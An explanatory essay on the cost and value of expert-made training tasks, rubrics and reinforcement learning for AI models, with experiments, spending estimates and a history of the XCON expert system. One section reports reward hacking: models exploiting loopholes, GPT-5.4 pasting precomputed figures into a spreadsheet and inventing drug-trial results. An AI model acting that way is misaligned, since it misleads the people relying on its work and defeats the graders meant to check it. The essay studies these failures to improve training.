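Handshake's training environment contains the task's files, software for editing spreadsheets and slides, and connections to three sources of company information: market data, official filings, and a service for details such as logos. The grader works inside the same environment, so it can open the finished spreadsheet and test the formulas.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack, roughly fifteen times the price of a simple website. If such a copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. One researcher complained that many cheap copies were too full of bugs to be useful.

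Handshake's 57 hours would cost several times the usual price of a task. Ordinary training tasks probably get much less checking than a public benchmark, on which a company stakes its reputation.

The computing can cost more than the expert. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. This supports its case for buying better tasks, because a developer who saves $500 on a faulty task may waste $2,400 training on it. Suppose a developer buys 500 buyout and similar tasks at $2,000 each and a $300,000 environment, then spends $1.2 million on computing. The total is $2.5 million, not far from the $3.04 million teaching cost in the earlier worked example.

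### From scores to changes in the weights

After a model has trained on general text, the next stage is usually fine-tuning on demonstrations. This works the same way, except that the model now predicts the steps of a good answer. It can learn something from a single good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts at the same task that differ in quality.

A common method of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

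advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model attempts the buyout spreadsheet four times and scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the first attempt has an advantage of +1.41 and the last has an advantage of −1.41. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the steps in the first attempt more likely and those in the last less likely. The two middle attempts have an advantage of zero, so they have no effect on the weights.

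The score doesn't show which steps were good. If the best attempt tracked the loan correctly but used ugly formatting, the procedure reinforces both. Over many attempts, ugly formatting appears in low-scoring spreadsheets as well as high-scoring ones, so its effects tend to cancel out. Correct loan calculations appear more often in the high-scoring ones, so the model learns to produce them. Learning this way is slow but needs no further work from the banker.

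If all four attempts get the same score, whether zero or perfect, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing. Demonstrations usually come first because they raise the model's chance of producing at least one partly successful attempt. Even then, a hard task wastes a lot of computing. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the grader only passes or fails it, 16 attempts will all fail 72% of the time, and 64 attempts will all fail 27% of the time. Partial credit helps because failed attempts can then get different scores depending on how close they came.

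GRPO also has a weakness when the attempts score nearly the same. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the best and worst attempts advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, the same as in the much wider spread above, though a difference of 0.01 may be only grading error. One variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these advantages are ±0.01, compared with ±0.3 for the wider spread.

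### Experiments with rubric-based training

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this kind of training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using about 20,000 medical questions and about as many scientific ones. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question 16 times, so one pass through the medical questions produced about 320,000 answers to grade, far more than doctors could have marked by hand.

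One question concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the dose in the reference answer is only about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula and another 5 for recommending the smaller dose, so a model that had learned only the formula would miss half of those points.

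In a separate experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They then tested each version on 1,000 conversations held back from training.

| How the model was trained | Score on the held-back conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark from an AI grader, no rubric | 23.9% |
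| Overall mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctor-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics worked much better than imitation, as Foody would expect. But the doctors' rubrics did no better than those an AI model wrote from good reference answers. If that holds in other fields, a developer could pay an expert to do the task once and have a model write most of the rubric. Scale sells expert work, so it had little reason to want this result.

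The weights may matter less than the experts expect. In another comparison, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. The best-performing method showed the grader the whole rubric and had it choose a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points.

An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, where style cannot affect the score, training with rubrics beat training with overall marks by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

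*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes two later extensions of the method. One project used automatic right-or-wrong checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Another project added criteria that penalise false reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

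At Handshake, Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 of the banking tasks and tested them on the other 20. Training with Dr. GRPO raised the smaller model's average score from 1% to 13% and the larger one's from 3% to 12%. The models also used their software tools more often. This shows that training with banking rubrics can improve a model's work on new banking tasks, but a spreadsheet that earns 13% of the points is of no use to a bank. The test was also small, and its 20 tasks came from the same process as the training tasks. The experiment doesn't show how many more examples a model would need to learn a useful skill.

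Some financial tasks can be taught without an elaborate environment. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used labels from experts at Bridgewater, an investment firm, to train a model to pick out the documents that matter to investors there. Sorting documents consists of many small, similar decisions, so each label is quick to make, whereas a buyout spreadsheet takes hours. The researchers report better results than the leading general models at a fraction of the cost. Thinking Machines, which worked with them, sells the fine-tuning service they used.

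### When experts disagree

The process assumes that experts can agree on what good work looks like. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models handle health questions, is the best public evidence on this. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some criteria subtract points for harmful or unhelpful content. The 262 physicians who helped make it had practised in 60 countries.

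OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met specific criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though most cases had only two graders. Physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of question, and OpenAI's AI grader agreed with them about as often.

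Most of the disagreement between doctors depended on the particular case rather than on a few unusually strict or lenient doctors. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual doctors, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Doctors were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, so clearer tasks would help, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

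The physicians agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad but disagreed about borderline ones. Early in training, a model's attempts vary widely, so a rough grader can rank them. As the model improves, its attempts become more alike, and training depends more and more on distinctions that experts don't agree on.

Bankers have similar trouble. Lau and colleagues found that different bankers noticed different flaws in the same work, and that committees struggled to agree on a rubric. Handshake's AI grader matched human judgements on 88.2% of criteria, slightly more often than bankers agreed with each other (84.6%). The grader Mercor used was right on 98.5%, but Mercor's criteria are often as simple as whether one number is correct. Such criteria are easy to grade but cover less of what makes a spreadsheet good.

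A single grading mistake can make training discourage good work. Suppose the grader wrongly fails the best of the four buyout attempts on the 5-point criterion. The attempt's score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 and its advantage from +1.41 to −0.58, so training makes the model less likely to produce spreadsheets like it. Long rubrics reduce this risk. If a grader misjudges about 12% of criteria, the criteria have equal weight, and the mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction, the typical error in the score is about 20 percentage points with three criteria but only 3 with 150.

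Another remedy is to pay for more opinions. Three or more physicians reviewed every example in a harder version of the test that OpenAI released in April 2026, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). This makes each example more reliable and more expensive.

### When contractors use chatbots

An expert working from home for $150 an hour can easily paste the task into a chatbot and submit the answer. A developer that trains on that answer has paid expert rates for something a model could already produce. One researcher told Barber and Denain that making sure contractors aren't doing this is part of the "grunt work" of quality control. A founder considered managing experts and checking their work harder than finding them. Both remarks come from interviews, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is.

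A ban on experts using AI would be hard to enforce and might not be desirable. Handshake gave its own bankers AI-drafted criteria to adapt because their rubrics had varied too much between similar tasks. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that this is reasonable as long as the expert's knowledge enters somewhere. AI-written rubrics worked as well as doctors' when they were based on good reference answers. Without those answers, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%, so copying from AI is most harmful when experts write the reference answer.

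Making tasks harder offers some protection against contributors who submit a chatbot's answers as their own. Mercor's contributors tested their draft tasks on leading models and revised them to expose the models' weaknesses. A chatbot's answer to such a task is likely to be wrong, and a second expert who solves the task independently has a good chance of noticing. But this check requires paying the second expert to redo all the work, which may be why Mercor did it for only a fifth of its tasks.

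### When a high score hides poor work

A model in training learns to do whatever raises its score, which may not be what the expert intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to it was the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug might search for a published solution or look at a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

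Spreadsheets allow a less obvious shortcut. Lau and colleagues had GPT-5.4 build a spreadsheet for a merger between two software companies, Datadog and PagerDuty. The model did the calculations in a separate program and copied only the results into Excel. A banker who changed the purchase price would have seen nothing else change, so the spreadsheet was useless for exploring the deal. It scored 22 out of 100 because the rubric covered more than the final figures. If the rubric had checked only those figures, the spreadsheet could have scored well, and training would have encouraged the model to build more like it.

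Invented information is harder to catch. On another task, GPT-5.4 had to compare several drugs in a table and cite its sources. It searched for official filings on one of the drugs, found none, and invented detailed trial results. A criterion that the table must be complete would reward this, and a grader could detect the invention only by checking the sources.

HealthBench shows how far a rubric score can be from ordinary professional practice. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, reports that physicians writing answers without AI scored 0.13, while physicians who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone. The models may well have given better answers, but 39% of the criteria concern completeness, so a busy doctor's sensible three-sentence answer will miss many points that a chatbot's long reply earns.

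Testing on held-back tasks doesn't solve this problem if the same kind of rubric grades them, because a model that has learned to exploit the rubric will do well on those too. Handshake therefore also had bankers rate the models' work without the rubrics, by how close it was to something they would send to their boss. In April 2026 they rated none of it ready to send. Models have improved since then, but Lau and colleagues' warning about the scores still applies: work that earns more than 95 points out of 100 can be unfit for a client if any of the lost points were for a serious mistake.

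## How much expert data a skill needs, and what can replace it

The teaching cost *F* grows with the number of examples a model needs, and early work on chatbots suggested that this number was small. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with ranked answers. About 40 contractors did the labelling. A year later a team led by Meta fine-tuned LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 43% of the time.

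LIMA had already learned most of what it knew from general text, so its 1,000 examples mainly had to teach it what a helpful answer looks like. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this to a student who already knows the answer without realising it and needs only a few good examples. A skill that people rarely write about should need more examples.

*LIMI* (2025) applies the same idea to agents, meaning models that carry out a series of steps with software tools. A model trained on 78 chosen examples scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench test, while one trained on 10,000 examples from another collection scored 47.8%. On a wider group of tests, the scores were 57.2% and 40.9%. The two collections differed in quality as well as size, so the result shows that 78 good examples can beat 10,000 worse ones, but not whether more good examples would improve the score further.

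### Experiments with a counted number of expert tasks

The best-documented experiments on professional work use APEX-Agents, a test of 480 banking, consulting and law tasks that Vidgen and colleagues built at Mercor. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes how a company called Applied Compute trained an open model, GLM-4.6, on 874 of Mercor's tasks. These were set in 50 simulated workplaces, none of which appears in the test. The model went through the tasks once, without demonstrations.

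Before training, the model fully passed 3.8% of the test's tasks on the first attempt, or about 18 of them. Afterwards it passed nearly twice as many overall and three times as many law tasks. The score rose in almost a straight line during training, which Foody and colleagues take as a sign that more data would bring further gains.

Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* that Applied Compute then used almost 2,000 tasks, and its new model passed 26.6% of the law tasks. But the company had also switched to a newer starting model, GLM-4.7, so we can't tell from the two results what effect the extra thousand tasks had.

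Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) gives a clearer before-and-after comparison. Training on 1,928 tasks raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, from 16.1% (about 77 tasks) to 27.3% (131 tasks). At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, the training data would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. If those pass rates applied to the worked example in the break-even section, the saving per task would rise from $2.33 to $15.75. At the higher price, the data would pay for itself after about 290,000 tasks, not counting engineering and computing costs.

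Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, has published two similar experiments, both by Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026). In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, they trained GLM-4.6 on 1,000 customer support tasks at an imaginary seller of computer parts and tested it on 150 others. In the later *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, they used 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars and web browsing. The starting model almost never succeeded at these, so they first fine-tuned it on 3,000 demonstrations from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6.

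| Expert tasks used in training | Kind of work | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 363, plus 3,000 model-made demonstrations | Office work (Mehta and colleagues) | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| 1,000 | Customer support (Mehta and colleagues) | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| 1,928 | Banking, consulting and law (Mercor) | 16.1% | 27.3% |

The smallest set of tasks produced the largest gain, but the models and tests were different. The office test had only 40 tasks, and the improvement on it was seven more tasks passed. None of these comparisons shows how the score changes when only the number of tasks grows, which a buyer would want to know. All of them come from companies that sell the data and have little reason to publish disappointing results.

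Even after training, the models failed most of the tasks. Hundreds or a couple of thousand expert tasks were enough to improve the models measurably, but not enough to produce one that a bank or law firm could leave to work unsupervised.

### What carries over to other work

Expert data is worth more if it also improves a model's work on tasks the experts never covered, an effect researchers call transfer. In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) gave Applied Compute's model from the 2,000-task experiment three tests built for other purposes. On one, GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, the share of the model's results at least as good as a professional's rose from 55.0% to 62.7%. On another, Toolathlon, which tests the use of many different programs, its score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%.

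The third test covered medicine, law, consulting and finance. After training that covered finance but not medicine, the model improved in medicine and got slightly worse in finance. Robinson attributes the medical gain to better working habits. In Robinson's example, both the original and the trained model identified the right kinds of test for a patient, but only the trained model included important details, such as taking biopsies during a colonoscopy, and it got a perfect score.

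A legal task from the earlier 874-task experiment shows a similar change. The model had to decide whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, it assumed that the payments matched each person's share of the company and wrote a professional-looking memo approving them. After training, it read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the sums and found that one shareholder had received too much in 2022 and 2024.

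Surge's office tasks included no software engineering, yet the model also improved on two software benchmarks, from 20.5% to 26.3% on one and from 44.9% to 47.7% on the other. It ran a formal test of its own code in 73% of attempts on the first benchmark, up from 38%. Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once and don't claim that the gains are statistically significant.

These results suggest that habits such as checking figures transfer more easily than knowledge. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which models learned to build a simple structure for sorting data and then tried a more complicated one. The training helped little with the harder structure, which required an operation the training had left out. Similarly, a model trained to check its sums may do better in medicine, but somebody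 still has to supply a hospital's rules for prescribing opioids.

Careful habits also raise the cost of each use. Applied Compute's model took fewer steps than GLM-4.7 but used about 2 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, four times as many as GLM-4.7. Foody and colleagues quote a price of 50 cents per million tokens read by GLM-4.7. At that rate, each task would cost about a dollar.

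### Patel's case that models learn badly

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel attributes the need for hundreds of experts per skill to models' poor sample efficiency. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens is about 100,000 times as much language as the person takes in, and 200 trillion is about a million times as much.

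One objection is that evolution has already done much of a person's training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. In his view, evolution found a good way of learning, but each person still has to learn almost everything from experience. Another objection is that people learn by seeing and touching, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens to their training data. Patel points out that blind and deaf people get much less sensory data and are just as intelligent.

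The comparison is still unfair to models in one respect, because they learn law, medicine and dozens of languages from all that text, far more than anyone learns from 200 million words. Patel's other example avoids this problem. An educated programmer can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but a model needs a great deal of expert help with each new skill, even after broad general training.

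Mercor's experiment offers Patel some support. If each of its 1,928 tasks took experts ten hours to make, far less than Handshake's 57, the total would be about 19,000 hours. That is more than nine years of full-time teaching, or fifty hours each from nearly 400 experts. The model still failed 73% of the test. Patel exaggerates in places, though. He writes that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice task, but the customer support experiment used only 16.

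### Why a larger model would not close the gap

Larger models learn more from the same amount of data, so perhaps developers could build a model big enough to learn as efficiently as a person. Patel's answer uses a formula from a 2022 DeepMind study known as Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. DeepMind's researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

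The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer who has divided a fixed computing budget in the best way cannot lower the loss by making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller. For this to be true, the two terms must satisfy:

α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β

The model-size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no model-size term at all, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss was back where it started. Because the data term depends on *D*^0.28, the amount of data could fall by a factor of:

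(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. If a model needs 100,000 times as much language as a person, no increase in its size would bring that below about 12,000 times. The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. With both exponents at 0.35, for example, the factor is about 7.2.

The calculation assumes that the formula holds for models far larger than any that DeepMind trained. It also describes learning from general text with one kind of model, so it can't be used directly to estimate how many spreadsheets a banker has to make. If the formula holds, increasing model size alone can't close the gap, though better data and training methods could still change the formula's constants.

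### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks those better methods already matter more than spending on experts. He estimates that if each AI company spent no more than about $100 million a year on human labelling, progress would be less than 25% slower, so a year's progress would take less than 16 months.

Greenblatt and Patel argued about this in August 2026 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Greenblatt estimated that AI companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. He said that training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have a better idea of which ones to build and AI now does much of the building. He also thinks most labelling requires good judgement more than expertise the model lacks.

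Patel replied that oil is about 1.5% of the world's economic output, yet the economy would stop without it. He also cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds training environments. He thought it would have been very difficult to improve GPT-3.5's programming in 2022 without human experts.

The oil comparison shows that a small share of spending can be indispensable. But Greenblatt proposes limiting expert data rather than removing it, and a country that had to keep its oil use at an earlier level would suffer much less than one that lost its oil altogether. At $2,000 each, $100 million would still buy 50,000 tasks. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises a ready-made collection of about that size, covering more than 30 fields.

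Greenblatt's 25% is a personal judgement that no published experiment has tested. Mercor provides some evidence that methods matter. Its engineers fixed faults in the software connecting a smaller Qwen model to its files and tools. For example, one slide-editing tool had returned an empty result even when it worked. The fixes raised the model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without training, about as much as one pass of training on the expert tasks would have. Giving each task equal weight in training, so that long attempts didn't dominate, added another 3.9 points.

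Training as a whole added 10 to 12 points, and Mercor concludes from this that data mattered more than the training method. But the gain came from data, method and computing together. Separating their effects would require training with fewer tasks and the same method.

The disagreement depends largely on how much training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others. Greenblatt says Anthropic doesn't appear to employ large numbers of mathematicians and security experts as labellers, yet its models keep improving in both fields. But in *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue attributes Anthropic's strength in cybersecurity and OpenAI's in mathematics to focused data collection, including specially made tasks. Both could be right, because a computer can check many answers in these fields and a developer can make useful tasks without many human experts. Law and medicine would be a harder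 test of Greenblatt's view.

Patel told Greenblatt that he and Jerry Han, a college student, were running an experiment to compare the effects of data and methods. They were training models with the best methods available in 2026 on datasets from each year since 2019, and with each year's methods on the 2026 data. If new data with old methods gave a better model than old data with new methods, the result would only partly support Patel, because Greenblatt argued that general datasets have improved mostly through better filtering of web pages, which he counts as research. To test Greenblatt's claim, the experiment would have to separate filtered web text from work that experts were paid to produce.

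### What AI companies spend on data

Some published estimates seem to contradict Greenblatt's ratio. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, calculate that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenue of suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor with the cost of the final training runs for leading models such as GPT-4o.

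Final runs are only part of a company's computing bill, which also includes experiments and failed attempts. If a company spends $1 billion a year on data, $300 million on final runs and $15 billion on all computing, data costs 3.3 times as much as the final runs but a fifteenth as much as all the computing. Both ratios can therefore be correct, but Greenblatt's ratio is the better guide to how a company divides its budget.

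Zhu and Kang also describe a database model that needed $360 of computing and 600 labelled examples, which they value at $60,000, assuming $100 each. Computing can be a much larger share of the cost for long professional tasks, since Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task is more than most tasks cost to buy.

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate that paying people to write all the text a model learns from would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model, based on 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. At $10 an hour and 1,000 words an hour, 10 trillion words would cost $100 billion. Companies got most of this text without paying its writers, so the estimate is an argument about fairness and a poor guide to what companies actually spend.

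The claim that each leading Western AI company spends more than $1 billion a year on data comes from Manu Sharma, chief executive of the data supplier Labelbox. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory* repeats it in an episode that Labelbox sponsored. Sharma gains if customers think their competitors are spending heavily. But his figure is compatible with willdepue's estimate of roughly $7 billion a year across all suppliers, which would allow several companies to spend about $1 billion each. If Sharma's figure is right, keeping to Greenblatt's limit would mean cutting a company's data budget by at least 90%.

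### Labels written by models

Cheaper substitutes for experts work better for some data shortages than for others. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. In a quantity shortage, a developer needs more of what it already has, such as extra programming tasks of the same difficulty. In a quality shortage, it needs better examples of a skill already in the data. In a coverage shortage, the data leaves a skill out, as when a developer has thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

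Models can produce large amounts of data cheaply. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on preference comparisons, spending the same amount on human and model-made data. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on what crowd workers earn, and a model-made one at one or two cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or between 50,000 and 100,000 model-made ones.

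On general helpfulness, the model-made data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it did better for two of the three models. On summarising, human data never caught up. The model-made data probably levelled off because a single small model wrote all the conversations, so later ones added little new. Human data kept improving the models as the budget grew, which makes it more attractive for a skill that millions of people will use. Splitting the money between the two kinds of data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

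Model-made labels also did well in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), which studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, while people labelled 5,000 for $416. Small programs trained on all the GPT-5.2 labels recognised hostile comments better than those trained on the human labels.

People still supplied the labels that set the standard for the final test, and GPT-5.2's advantage depended on the researchers' decision to split the judgement into two questions. The researchers had done this because human workers disagreed too much when answering a single question. Once someone has worked out how to ask the question, a model can answer it thousands of times. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues found that models write good medical rubrics when they start from good reference answers.

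The human labels in both studies came from crowd workers or were priced at crowd-worker rates, so neither study shows that a model can replace a lawyer. Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, tested a compromise in which three models label each sentence and an expert sees only the uncertain ones. They used Korean company documents that experts had labelled for environmental and social information. When all three models agreed and were at least 90% confident, they matched the expert label 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for a single model.

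That strict rule settled only 33% of sentences at the first stage, which decides whether a sentence is relevant, so experts would still have to read 671 of every 1,000. Lowering the required confidence to 70% settled 84% and would leave experts only 160 to read, but the results agreed less with the experts' own labels. Expert labelling gets cheaper this way, but the buyer has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

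### Practice tasks built by models

Greenblatt's claim that AI can build environments is easiest to test where a computer can check the result. Hakimi and colleagues needed people to say what counts as hostile, but running a program is enough to find out what it prints. In *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, Schröder (2026) trained small models this way, without any human-written practice tasks. In one experiment, a model invented short programs, predicted their output, and trained on the ones it got wrong. Its accuracy on a separate exam rose from 5.1% to 13.2% over four rounds.

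In another experiment, a larger model read the manual for Vim, a text editor, then wrote and solved editing tasks. A small model trained on the solutions that worked. On a human-written exam, the share of attempts it passed rose from zero to up to 3.5%, while the larger model passed 62%. The small model improved five to ten times as much on new tasks from the larger model, so a developer who measured progress with machine-made tasks alone would have overestimated it by that factor.

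Experts and models can also divide the work. In Surge's office experiment, people wrote the 363 tasks and the scoring rules, and Kimi K2.6 produced the demonstrations. The researchers kept only attempts that scored above 0.9, which left about eight demonstrations per task. Each hour of expert time yields more demonstrations this way, but only if an existing model can sometimes do the task.

Once models are good at a subject, useful tasks become harder to write. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that one expert used to think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but found this harder with its successor, GPT-5. If an expert were paid $100 an hour for a forty-hour week, each task would cost $1,000 at four tasks a week and $4,000 at one.

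Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it matches the best human experts, because there is nobody better to copy. AI systems would then have to produce better examples themselves, perhaps by spending much longer on a problem than usual. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it replaces expert pay with computing costs.

### Records of real work

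Coverage is harder to get from a model, which cannot write down a procedure it has never seen. Records of people at work can help because they include steps that an expert might forget to mention. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o read expert tutors' conversations, wrote out the unstated knowledge behind them and used it to answer students. With only a few conversations, its answers were inconsistent and usually no better than the tutors' own. The answers improved as it read more, then levelled off once it had learned most of what the tutors did. The tutors had already held these conversations, so nobody had to pay them to write rubrics.

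*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) proposes learning from the records that AI agents leave as they work, and uses 516 customer and employee support tasks as one of its tests. An agent passes only if the company's database ends up exactly right, so it can decide a refund correctly and still fail by recording the decision in a non-standard way. An outside expert would have trouble teaching such conventions, but a company's own records contain many examples of them.

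Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI developers would have about 300 years of experience of every job. Many firms would refuse to share such recordings, and the recordings wouldn't show which decisions were good. Experts would still have to judge some of the work, particularly in jobs where a mistake may not be noticed for years.

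### Learning on the job

People learn much of a job after they start it. Greenblatt thinks AI could do the same if developers train models to pick up unfamiliar work quickly instead of teaching them every job in advance. He says a model can already learn as much about a large body of code in an hour as a person learns in a few weeks. But it then stops improving, and understands the code less well than someone who has worked on it for two years.

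Patel doubts that general ability can achieve so much. He told Greenblatt that a clever recent graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that somebody good at learning new subjects, with time to practise and talk to people, would do a fairly good job.

Today's models usually learn on the job by reading instructions and documents along with the task. Their weights don't change, so they must reread the material for each task. This lowers the teaching cost *F* but raises the per-use cost *v*. Reading 2 million tokens of company documents before each task would cost about $1 with GLM-4.7 and about $20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Foody and colleagues put at 20 times the price for long tasks. At $20 a task, a firm with 400 tasks a year might pay the $8,000 to avoid a multimillion-dollar training project. At 500,000 tasks a year, the same reading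 would cost $10 million, and training would be cheaper.

Forethought expects AI eventually to find a much more efficient way of learning. A network trained to play chess is poor at the board game Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned both games using the same method. Similarly, a learning method that AI developed on computer tasks might work for law or medicine, even if the model itself knew nothing about them. The model would then need about as much teaching as a person does, and would no longer need hundreds of experts per skill.

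This forecast assumes that AI first becomes able to do AI research without people. Forethought acknowledges that a lack of data could significantly delay that step, because few records show how skilled researchers choose experiments. If training on some research tasks transfers poorly to others, developers may have to collect expert examples for most of the work of AI research before they can do without the experts.

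## Costs that continue after the model has been taught

In 1979 John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began something close to what Foody now proposes. Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose from a wide variety of components, and some orders contained parts that would not work together or lacked parts the computer needed. Technical editors read each order, caught the mistakes and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. McDermott's group built an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Digital called it XCON, and one of its rules helped decide whether a particular disc could go in a cabinet.

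Digital said XCON saved it about $40 million a year, according to a University of Auckland course text. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower figure of $25 million and reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Both savings figures are second-hand, and Digital had a reason to advertise XCON's success because it sold computers to AI researchers.

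Digital had to keep paying to update the rules. Polit was working at Digital in 1983 when he gave the talk that was edited into *R1 And Beyond*. In it, he recalls that the university delivered about 750 rules in 1980. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain the system themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because a system that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. Digital eventually gave its maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

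By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, 1987). That is about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the original system contained. XCON still worked well but was getting harder to change, so Digital developed a new programming language and began writing a successor in it.

Skipping updates would quickly have caused mistakes. Suppose an order depends on ten rules, and half of all rules change each year at random. After a month without updates, the chance that all ten are still correct is 0.5^(10/12), or 56%, so 44% of orders would use at least one outdated rule. Real changes probably affected new products most, so orders for older products would have had fewer errors.

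AT&T had a program similar to Digital's, and its rules for some telephone equipment changed almost as fast. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who describe the program in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, found the timing of the changes harder to deal with than the number, because the people updating the program couldn't control when a new product came out.

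### What yearly updates do to the calculation

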